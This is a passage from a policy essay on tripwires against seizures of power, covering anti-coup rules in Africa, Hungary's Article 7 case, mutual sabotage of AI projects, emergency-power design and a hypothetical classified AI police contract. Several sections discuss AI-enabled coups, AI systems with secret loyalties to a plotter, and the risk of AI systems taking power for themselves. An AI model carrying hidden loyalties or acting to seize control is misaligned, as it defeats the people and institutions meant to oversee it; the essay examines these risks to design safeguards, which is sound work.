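The rate fell by more than 40 per cent after the declaration, but the numbers are small. Even if the underlying rate had stayed the same, a fall this large would happen by chance about one time in ten.

Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016), in *Combating Coups D'État In Africa, 1950–2014*, also found a meaningful decline in coup activity, more pronounced than the one the end of the Cold War had brought. The Africa Center's summary of the research, published under the same title, credits regional organisations that adopted and enforced clear penalties. But Powell and his co-authors found that the African Union was no less effective against states over which it should have had little leverage. If sanctions deterred plotters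 by threatening their countries' economies, they should have worked less well there.

The rule may have changed what officers expected of one another. A colonel may hesitate to join a regime that every neighbouring state has promised to shun, regardless of how much economic damage the sanctions would do. Coups may also have declined across the continent for other reasons, such as economic growth or the end of several civil wars. The figures alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

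The decline did not last. According to ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution institute, by September 2017 Africa had gone two years without a coup attempt, the longest such period since decolonisation. The following month Kamissa Camara, later Mali's foreign minister, suggested that the time for coups was over. In November the Zimbabwean army removed Robert Mugabe, and the AU did not suspend Zimbabwe. The period in the 2020–2023 row was chosen because it was bad, but a rule that had permanently changed officers' calculations should have prevented it.

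Inconsistent enforcement may be part of the reason. *The Fading of the Anti-Coup Norm* (2017) says that the new standards require other states to help restore the ousted leader and keep coup leaders out of politics, but that the norm has remained limited. In April 2025 the general who had led Gabon's coup won its presidential election with about 95 per cent of the vote, and the AU lifted its sanctions within weeks. *Patterns of African Union Sanctions on Coups d’État* (2025) argues that the AU imposes and lifts sanctions according to its members' political interests as well as the principle of civilian control. These decisions give plotters reason to expect that sanctions against them would also be lifted.

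### Niger and Benin

On 26 July 2023 Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum. Four days later ECOWAS threatened to use force if the junta did not reinstate him within a week. It closed borders and stopped financial transactions, and Nigeria cut off the electricity that made up about 70 per cent of Niger's supply. After the deadline passed, ECOWAS activated its standby force and said it had chosen a day to intervene, but it never sent troops in.

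By the time ECOWAS issued the ultimatum, Niger's army command had already backed the coup and the junta was holding Bazoum hostage. Mali and Burkina Faso, also ruled by juntas, said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war on them. Nigeria would have supplied most of the troops, but its Senate urged the president to find a peaceful solution. ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions in February 2024. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso left the bloc in January 2025, so its rules no longer applied to them.

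ECOWAS and its members responded within hours to the attempted coup in Benin. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Bénin : un an après, retour sur la tentative de coup d’État* (2026) describes the confusion in Cotonou on the morning of 7 December 2025, when soldiers tried to overthrow the government. They announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon, but he was free and most of the army remained loyal. At his government's request, Nigerian jets attacked the rebels that day, and ECOWAS ordered its standby force to deploy. By evening Talon was back on television. A year later, according to allAfrica's *Un an après la tentative de putsch au Bénin* (2026), the authorities had arrested about 80 people, but the alleged leader, Lieutenant-Colonel Pascal Tigri, was still at large.

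ECOWAS had the legal power to use force in both Benin and Niger. In Benin it only needed to help a government that still controlled most of the country, whereas in Niger it would have had to invade. The coup in Guinea-Bissau supports this explanation. Soldiers took power there eleven days before the attempt in Benin, and ECOWAS suspended the country but did not reverse the coup, although it already had a military mission there.

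Nigeria also had its own reasons to act, because it borders Benin and its government feared a coup at home. Hessoun (2026), in *Face à la contagion des coups d'État ouest-africains*, reports that Nigeria's defence minister said in May that any coup in Nigeria would fail, months after the authorities had broken up a military plot against President Bola Tinubu. Nigeria's promise to punish coups is therefore more believable when a coup would threaten Nigeria itself than when it happens farther away.

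The rules didn't deter the soldiers in Benin, but outside force helped to defeat them. Defeating them would have been much harder if their leader, Tigri, had commanded most of the country's armed drones, because outside forces would have had few loyal forces to support. An intervention against an AI-enabled coup would therefore have to start even sooner than the one in Benin did.

### Why incumbents usually escape

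Talon had already weakened Benin's democracy, and no foreign troops had come to stop him. No opposition party could run in the 2019 parliamentary election, and in November 2025 parliament lengthened presidential terms from five years to seven. ECOWAS had done little to protect his opponents, although it later defended him, as an elected president, against soldiers.

The contrast was even sharper in Guinea, where President Alpha Condé changed the constitution in 2020 and used the change to win a third term. The AU did not suspend Guinea, although the African Charter's fifth trigger could have applied. When soldiers overthrew Condé in September 2021, the AU suspended the country within five days.

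A coup is easy to recognise when soldiers announce it on television, but a constitutional amendment usually follows a lawful procedure, so other governments have to judge its purpose. In *Presidential Term Limits and the African Union*, Wiebusch and Murray treat attempts to manipulate term limits as a separate category of undemocratic constitutional change. In *The Loophole in Chapter 8 Article 23 (D) and (E)*, Akamo and Ukeje (2023) argue that an incumbent can also avoid the fourth trigger by manipulating an election, since the duty to hand over power arises only if the opposition wins. Other heads of government judge all these cases, and several of them have stayed in office by similar means.

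The EU had stronger institutions and more money, but was also slow to act against Viktor Orbán in Hungary. He took office in 2010 with a two-thirds majority, which let his party write a new constitution and reshape the courts and the media. The European Parliament began Article 7 proceedings only in 2018, over judicial independence, corruption, media freedom and fundamental rights, according to tportal's *Orban otišao, a pada i najteža mjera EU-a protiv Mađarske* (2026). Other governments held hearings but never voted. Poland had faced its own proceedings since 2017, and the two countries had promised to block any sanctions on each other.

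Withholding money had more effect. In December 2022 EU governments froze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funding, and Hungary later passed reforms to its courts. But the European Commission released about €10 billion in December 2023, the day before a summit at which EU leaders needed Hungary not to veto membership talks with Ukraine. A government that can veto other decisions can use that power to bargain down its penalty.

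Hungarian voters removed Orbán in April 2026. His successor, Péter Magyar, had campaigned partly on recovering the frozen money, so the penalty may have helped indirectly, but this was a country where an opposition could still win an election. In September, Euronews expected a final decision on the Article 7 proceedings early in 2027 (*MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary*, 2026). In *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*, the EPP Group argues that the country no longer breaches EU values. Magyar's party belongs to that group, the largest in the European Parliament. In December, Euronews reported resistance from the rival Socialists (*Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny*, 2026).

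A president who gradually automates the army under his own command would look much more like Orbán than Tigri, so an international rule triggered only by a visible coup would not apply to him.

### Sabotage as a penalty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a harsher proposal, which would punish an early step toward seizing power. They argue that major powers will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

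*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces. The rivals could not trust its promises, so they would spy on its projects and disable any that seemed about to succeed. They might begin with cyberattacks and go on to destroy data centres. A state that expected this sabotage would have little reason to seek sole control.

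The main trigger in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves rather than merely assisting human researchers. To keep the threat from causing a war, states would discuss their red lines, agree on a ladder of increasingly severe responses and let one another verify what their data centres were doing.

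In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that, if so, its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down if they did.

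| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not cause a long delay | 28% |
| China causes a long delay, and the US refuses to back down | 17% |
| China causes a long delay, and the US backs down | 25% |

These are one person's guesses, and the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. Even so, the third row deserves as much attention as the fourth. On these figures, two in five of the attacks that cause a long delay would leave both countries in an escalating conflict.

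### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage might not deter a determined rival. A state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it has little to lose by continuing.

A little algebra shows when they are right. Let *V* be what a state would gain by winning the race, *q* the chance that its project survives sabotage, and *D* any damage from an attack beyond the loss of the project. Compared with stopping, racing is worth

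*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D*

If *V* is 100 and *q* is 20 per cent, the threat deters only when *D* is more than 25. An attack that only destroys the project has a *D* of zero, so it deters nobody. Harsher attacks deter better, but they are also more likely to start a war.

If the state were rewarded for stopping with a joint slowdown worth 30 to it, it would do better to stop even if *D* were zero. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the ability to sabotage each other gives both sides a reason to negotiate. They add that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it fails to stop a project, because the rival has to spend time and money protecting its data centres.

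### Unclear thresholds and poor visibility

It is also hard to tell when a state has crossed the line. AI already does much of the work at the leading companies, and the change from assisted to fully autonomous research may not happen on any particular day. Delaney points out that the United States could add computing power in small steps and never give China a clear moment to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals may not have wanted to. Everyone would also notice such an attack, whereas research inside a company's data centre is much easier to misread, and the two sides may sincerely disagree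 about whether it has crossed a line.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes why such research is hard to observe. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when its cheap R1 model surprised American officials. Progress may also be too fast to follow, or spread across many laboratories. And a spy checking for a dangerous project can steal its secrets, so monitoring may look like an attempt to win the race.

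Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and the United States mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence and attacks. If both sides fear such a mistake, each has a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but attribute them to the race for superintelligence itself. They argue that agreed verification would reduce the dangers, and that most projections leave months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. Their defence is reasonable for MAIM with inspections, but much less so for MAIM that relies on spies alone.

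The balance may also be temporary. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that it would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if better security made covert sabotage impossible, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney criticise the analogy with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on stopping a project in time, so it doesn't need the reliable retaliation that nuclear deterrence does.

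### Developments in 2026

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was also hit. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* calls this the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that all three went offline, disrupting banking and payments. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* interprets the strikes as part of an attempt to re-establish deterrence.

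Iran's strikes showed that fairly cheap weapons can disable data centres, but Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. It says they might still take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

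Researchers disagree about whether to make data centres easier or harder to attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only while data centres remain vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve too little to be tempting. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that reassurance need only last until the strategic situation changes.

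The proposals also differ on how precise a threat should be. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States keep its detailed plans for responding to theft or sabotage classified and publish a deliberately less specific warning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, spells out when members may take "Protective Actions" against a state that develops superintelligence. Force would be a last resort and would have to stop once the threat was gone. The draft's explicit terms are the better model for a tripwire because they also limit the states that enforce it. Without those limits, a government could call any attack on a rival's data centres protective.

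None of these schemes is designed to protect people from their own rulers. China would fear American superintelligence whether Congress or one man controlled it. The threat of sabotage could help a would-be ruler, who could cite it as a reason to bring every AI project under military command and keep the opposition out of them. Foreign governments might do more to prevent a coup if they offered to restrain their own projects in return for divided control of the leading country's AI.

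### A regime that needs nobody abroad

Penalties between states work when their targets need something from the states imposing them. *Economic Interdependence and Post-Coup Democratization* (Chacha and Powell, 2016) notes that hope for democracy after a coup rests on the belief that foreign governments have enough leverage to force a return to civilian rule. Niger's junta stayed in power despite losing most of its imported electricity. A ruler whose AI systems ran the economy and the army might care even less about losing foreign aid or a seat at the United Nations.

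Most countries that might suffer an AI-enabled coup don't make their own chips or frontier models. If the army's AI runs on another country's servers, or needs regular updates from a foreign company, the supplier can cut it off, and the ruler loses part of the army's strength as well as money. This could be a much stronger penalty than suspension from the African Union. The penalty would fail if another supplier stepped in, or if the regime already had copies of the models and enough chips to run them.

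The leading AI country would be much harder to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the supply chain for the best AI hardware is fragile enough for powerful states to block it for months or years. Blocking it could slow a regime that still needed new chips, but the regime's existing chips would keep working. If its own factories could replace them, an embargo would achieve little. Sabotage might still work until AI-designed defences made it impossible.

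So foreign governments would have to act while the country still needed them. Delaney argues that normal international pressure would no longer apply to a state that had gained a decisive advantage. He suggests that the United States could commit itself beforehand by training its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build a successor without this safeguard. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint. Other states would also need to be able to check that the safeguard existed and that nobody in Washington could remove it.

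## Who should declare that a tripwire has been crossed, and what should follow?

Every tripwire depends on someone trusted to say whether it has been crossed. For example, foreign governments that wanted proof that nobody in Washington had removed a safeguard would need an inspector they trusted. A body with the authority to declare that a president has crossed a limit can stop a seizure of power, but it can also disable an innocent rival or stay silent when an ally crosses the limit.

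Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that states need to know who will act, and with what authority, well before a threshold is reached. Otherwise, a dispute about whether it has been crossed can block a joint response, as similar disputes have in climate negotiations. In a pilot study, they rated 13 government capabilities against imagined AI crises. Governments seemed less able to improvise a response to concentrated power, or to AI that escapes control, than to AI-assisted cyber or biological attacks, which existing institutions could partly handle. The finding is tentative, since no capability received more than two ratings. It is plausible, though, because many countries have a cyber agency but few, if any, have an office responsible for responding if a president automates the police.

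### Alarms as weapons

An incumbent could use a tripwire against an opposition governor's police force or an AI company that criticises him, as governments have abused laws against hostile parties. The vaguer the trigger, the easier this is. Ackerman (2004), a legal scholar who designed emergency powers for use after terrorist attacks, rejects "clear and present danger" as a trigger. Security services always describe threats as serious, and their reports are secret, so a leader can nearly always cite a serious threat. Ackerman would allow emergency powers only after an actual attack, because no politician can invent one.

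AI tripwires must trigger before an attack, but they can still be based on facts that are hard to invent, such as who can command a fleet of drones. An intelligence forecast that a rival is planning something is much easier to slant, so it should never trigger a response on its own.

Even an honest alarm may only change who is likely to seize power. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that audits for secret loyalties could weaken companies as a check on governments, because they might expose a switch that a well-meaning company had hidden to shut off systems a government misused. Government oversight of companies also strengthens the government. Her example is a weak argument against audits, since a hidden switch protects the public only as long as the chief executive means well. A publicly declared switch controlled by several institutions would give the same protection with less risk.

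The wording of a tripwire law also affects who will support it. Hadshar's profile of the problem was originally about "AI-enabled coups", but she changed the subject to "extreme power concentration", partly because she expected people to fight less over it. A president's own party will find it easier to support a law that orders a "command review" than one that triggers a "coup alarm".

### Fear of someone else's seizure

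A warning that someone may seize power can also provoke a seizure. Suppose a leader values sharing power with rivals at 50, ruling alone at 40 and living under a rival at 0. He is certain he could take power now, and he believes that if he waits, a rival will take it with probability *q*. Waiting is then worth 50(1 − *q*) to him, which is less than the 40 he would get from ruling alone once *q* passes 20 per cent. A public alarm that raised his estimate of *q* from 10 to 30 per cent would therefore give him a reason to seize power, even though he would prefer to share it.

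If his own attempt would fail half the time and leave him under a rival's rule, trying to seize power would be worth 20, and he would wait unless *q* exceeded 60 per cent. Safeguards that make every seizure likely to fail therefore also make leaders less afraid of one another. Announcing that a rival is dangerous, with no sign that anyone can stop that rival, makes them more afraid.

Leaders may respond to this fear less dramatically, such as by putting their own allies in charge of supervising AI companies. They may also race faster against a foreign power. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that adversaries become more likely to take extreme preventive action if they see American AI development as a severe enough threat. A government that responds to an alarm should therefore tell its rivals, at home and abroad, what it is doing and what limits it has accepted.

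### Safeguards that could help a rogue AI

Measures against human plotters can change the risk that AI systems take power for themselves. Finnveden, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, says that anyone who thinks a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover has to be careful about this effect. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance of a human takeover by 2 percentage points but raises the chance of an AI takeover by 0.5 points. It does more good than harm only if a human takeover is more than a quarter as bad as an AI takeover.

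Guarding against human coups usually helps guard against rogue AI too. Finnveden notes that a government worried about coups might insist on many more audits of AI systems, which would also reveal systems with dangerous goals of their own. He adds that a human plotter would probably make things easy for a rogue AI. The plotter would have to trust the AI systems and couldn't easily ask people to watch them, because most people would oppose the plot.

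In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson said that the aims clash mainly over whether to merge AI development into one project. He thinks a single project designed to prevent coups could be safer than the present arrangement, but that several regulated projects would be safer still. The response to a crossed tripwire should leave people able to supervise the AI, which would rule out an order forcing a company to hand its models to a ministry within a week without the staff who monitor them.

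### Who could decide

The table compares six possible deciders.

| Body | Speed | Expertise | Independence | If the plotter controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Days for a temporary order, months for a ruling | Law, little AI | Good if judges are hard to remove | Its ruling makes the seizure look lawful |
| Legislature | Days | Mixed | Poor if the president's party has a majority | The majority clears its own leader |
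| Independent agency | Days | High | Depends on who can dismiss its head | It reports that all is well |
| Panel of rival parties | Days, unless it deadlocks | Needs expert staff | Good while the parties remain rivals | Dissenting members can still go public |
| Several AI companies | Hours | Highest | Poor, since they compete for contracts | They keep quiet together |
| Automatic rule | Immediate | Fixed when legislators write it | Good if the data are honest | False data stop it from going off |

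Courts are least reliable during a panic. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from a military area. Hugo Black, whom Ackerman calls a great civil libertarian, wrote the opinion. In 1988 Congress compensated people who had been held in the internment camps. Judges are better at deciding whether a response should continue after some weeks than at deciding whether to start one.

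Legislators and judges will also struggle to assess the evidence if only the executive has good AI. Hadshar proposes giving both access to excellent systems, which would help them question a ministry's account of what its AI can do.

AI companies know the most about the technology, but each gains if an alarm shuts down a competitor, and most want government contracts. Davidson suggests a better use for their rivalry, one that wouldn't require either company's executives to vote on anything. Two companies with independently built systems could examine each other's models for secret loyalties. One company's system could also operate a robot that the other company's system could shut down.

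An automatic rule is fast and nobody can bribe it, but it can't handle a situation its writers did not foresee. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and asked whether machines loyal to the law would make such changes impossible. Davidson agreed that even a carefully written rule might lock in too much, and added that a government that automates its army settles in advance which side the army will take in a constitutional crisis, because no neutral default exists. This is a good reason to have automatic rules freeze machines in place and let people decide who is right. Freezing the machines is not quite neutral either, since grounding drones helps whichever side has more soldiers.

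Republican Rome guarded against self-serving declarations of emergency. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the two consuls to appoint a dictator, but the consul who made the appointment could not choose himself, and the dictator served for at most six months. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three centuries and says that none broke the time limit. Sulla and Julius Caesar, whose armies were loyal to them personally, later revived the office without the limit. Separating the person who declares an emergency from the person who gains power from it is worth copying, but it worked only while soldiers obeyed the Republic.

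No single body is at once fast, expert and hard to capture, so the work should be divided. An agency can take the measurements, an automatic rule can start the mildest response, a panel of rivals can choose anything harsher, and a court can review the panel's decisions.

### How many votes to require

Suppose a panel has five members, and a would-be ruler has a 20 per cent chance of capturing each one, independently of the rest. Uncaptured members always vote correctly. The ruler may want to block a real alarm or to force a false one against a rival.

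| Votes needed to act | Chance that captured members can block a real alarm | Chance that they can force a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% |

Requiring more votes makes a rule harder to abuse but easier to block. Legislators can set different thresholds for different responses, such as two votes for an inspection, which does little harm if someone forces it, and four to close a company. The real risks are higher than those in the table, because a president who can capture one member can probably capture others in the same way. Having different institutions choose the members therefore helps.

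### Powers that run out

Emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. Israel has been under an official state of emergency since its creation, and a simple majority can renew it every year. Ackerman proposes making each renewal harder than the last.

| Period | Support needed |
|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | The executive alone |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority |
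| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Each further two months | 80% |

At the last stage, just over a fifth of legislators can end the emergency. A president who knows this has reason to use the powers sparingly, but also to hide any abuses. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to every document. The opposition would propose three candidates to chair each committee, and the governing party would pick one. An opposition-led inquiry would follow within a year of the emergency's end.

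South Africa has a simpler version, in which renewals eventually need a 60 per cent vote. This would not have restrained its governing party after it won 266 of 400 seats in the 1999 election. Poland allows an emergency to last 90 days, with a single 60-day extension, regardless of circumstances. Ackerman thinks such a rigid limit encourages a government that still faces a real danger to break the law.

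Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, doubt that any of this would work as planned. They expect that after a few declarations that looked like false alarms in hindsight, the public would treat the next one as an empty political exercise. They also think politicians would find the label hard to refuse once it existed, because few would tell the families of a dozen people killed in a shopping mall that the attack was too small to be an emergency. Finally, they think preventing attacks mostly takes patient, constant work, and that Ackerman's scheme of temporary powers is "broad where it needs to be narrow" for that purpose.

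This argument is strong against a general "AI emergency" that would release unspecified powers, but much weaker against a short list of responses, each tied to its own sign. A permanent right to inspect the command systems of armed machines is narrow and constant, two qualities Tribe and Gudridge recommend, and it can be used without any declaration.

Ackerman's rule of rising majorities also suits some AI tripwires better than others. He designed it to end powers that the executive uses against other people. If the response instead restrains the executive, for example by stopping a president from buying more police robots, the same rule would let the president's allies lift the restraint with 21 per cent of the votes. Measures against a company, a city or a private citizen should therefore lapse unless growing majorities renew them, while a restraint on the executive should last until an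 outside test shows that the dangerous arrangement has gone. The president could end such a restraint at any time by sharing command.

AI systems introduced during a crisis should also have an expiry date. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) recommends sunset clauses that automatically end the use of tools such as contact-tracing apps and expanded predictive policing, and independent boards that can revoke permission earlier. A surveillance system still works after its legal authority has lapsed, so the clause should require the operator to delete the data and disable the software, and an auditor to confirm both.

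### Making false alarms cheap

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn that without a decision process agreed in advance, officials tend to intervene too early or too late. A graduated response reduces both errors by letting officials start early with steps they can undo. In the pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. Containing an AI system's deployment ranked above them only when the researchers counted decisive measures alone. If fuller studies produce similar results, a government could start coordinating before deciding how much risk to accept.

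The burden of proof can change between the steps. Once auditors have found that an office may hold sole command of an arsenal, it is reasonable to ask the office to prove that it doesn't, because an innocent office can do so with a short test, while outsiders may never find proof of a plot. Anyone who wants to arrest an official or permanently close a company should have to prove wrongdoing, because a short test can't restore what the official or company would lose.

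Harsh responses should also require several signs. Suppose 1 per cent of programmes hide a plot, and each of three independent signs appears in 60 per cent of plots and 5 per cent of harmless programmes.

| Signs required | Plots caught | Harmless programmes caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 94% | 14% | 6% |
| Any two | 65% | 0.7% | 47% |
| All three | 22% | 0.01% | 95% |

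Given the losses assumed earlier in the probability rule, one sign justifies an inspection and two justify a shutdown. Requiring all three would miss most plots. But the signs must be independent. A programme that is secret for good reasons may report late and also turn auditors away, so seeing both signs is little more evidence of a plot than seeing one.

A careful plotter might stay below every limit. If the limit is 50 per cent each for drones, police robots and surveillance systems, an official could hold 45 per cent of each. Legislators can add a rule that requires an inspection when the average share across all three reaches 40 per cent. This rule would also catch some large, harmless ministries, which is tolerable as long as the only consequence is an inspection.

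Finally, people who lose money through a false alarm should get it back. Ackerman would compensate everyone wrongly detained in an emergency. For AI tripwires, a public fund could pay for the delays an alarm causes. If the panel had to pay from its own budget, its members might hesitate to act on good evidence. The fund should pay nothing to a company that obstructed the inspectors, since the company could otherwise profit from prolonging an alarm.

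### An illustration: the classified police contract

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a government plans to give one company's AI 60 per cent of the posts in its 50,000-member domestic security force, and it classifies the contract. It will transfer 5 per cent of the force's posts each month. The legislature's advisers think the remaining officers could no longer stop the machines once the AI held 40 per cent of the posts, which would take eight months.

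Three years earlier, before anyone knew who would now be in office, the legislature passed a law that names three signs.

| Sign | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| One supplier's AI is due to fill more than a quarter of the posts | Auditors with security clearance, who check every classified payment |
| One or two officials can direct the armed drones without anyone else | Inspectors who test the command system |
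| The ministry keeps inspectors out for more than five days | The inspectors and an opposition-led committee |

The governing party, the opposition, the supreme court, the regional governments and the national audit office each choose one member of a five-person panel. The law also requires every armed drone to carry a shutdown system from a second company. Day 0 is the day the auditors report the contract. In the worst case, posts start to move that same day.

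| Response | What starts it | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One sign, automatically | Inspectors read the contract and test who can command the drones; officers due to leave stay on the payroll | Begins by day 3 and ends by day 21 |
| Second | Two signs and three votes, or two signs and no vote by the deadline | No more posts move, and the second company grounds the drones | Day 28 |
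| Third | Two signs that persist, four votes and a court's approval | The company withdraws its AI and officers return to their posts | Day 60 |

Suppose first that the ministry is innocent and classified the contract to hide where its cameras are. Its security office finds a mistake in the inspectors' clearance papers and turns them away for more than five days. That makes two signs, and on day 25 the panel votes three to two for the second response. The inspectors get in on day 39 and find that four officials must approve every order to the drones. Their certificate ends the freeze by day 42 without another vote.

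By then the contract has lost 17 days, so the fund pays the company $5.1 million, at $300,000 a day. The inspectors destroy their copies of the contract, and the panel publishes a statement that it found no attempt to concentrate command. The second company keeps its shutdown system in place because one supplier will still fill most of the posts.

If the minister is guilty, the inspectors find an account in his office that can direct every drone. The panel freezes the transfer on day 22. The minister promises to delete the account, but a test on day 40 shows that it still works, so four members vote for withdrawal and the court agrees by day 60. At most 5 per cent of the posts have moved, and the officers who held them are still on the payroll and can return the next morning.

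### The same case with a captured panel

Now suppose that the president has quietly won over the panel members chosen by his party, the supreme court and the audit office, which also employs the inspectors. The first response still begins on time, because nobody has to approve it. But the inspectors test a demonstration system instead of the real one and report that four officials must approve each order. On day 24 the panel votes three to two to clear the contract. The automatic freeze on day 28 never happens, because it applies only if the panel fails to vote. The court has no case to hear, and after eight months the machines hold 40 per cent of the posts.

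The two dissenting members can publish their objections, and the opposition-led committee can confirm how many posts are due to move. Many voters will see the dispute as an ordinary party quarrel. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that elites may likewise find it hard to tell normal corruption from a change that would permanently remove them from power.

The law should let any two members send in inspectors they choose, who would test the real system and find the minister's account. It should also require four votes to clear a contract instead of three to freeze it. The president's three members could then no longer clear it alone, and the freeze would begin on day 28. But two stubborn opposition members could hold up an honest contract at a cost of $300,000 a day, so a successful test by both teams of inspectors should end the freeze whatever the panel thinks.

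The president could also use his three members against an opposition-run city whose police rely on a single AI supplier and have just turned away inspectors from the audit office. The three could freeze the city's purchases and ground its drones, but the freeze would lapse after a month unless they won a fourth vote. They could not arrest the mayor or take over the police, because the law lists no such response.

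He might ignore a freeze on his own contract, so the law gives separate duties to people outside the ministry. Treasury officials must stop the payments, the supplier must stop its updates, and the second company must ground the drones. If he controls all of them too, the only remaining check is the people still serving in the force. On day 28 they hold at least 47,500 of the 50,000 posts and can refuse to continue the transfer. After eight months they hold 30,000, which the legislature's advisers expect to be too few to stop it.
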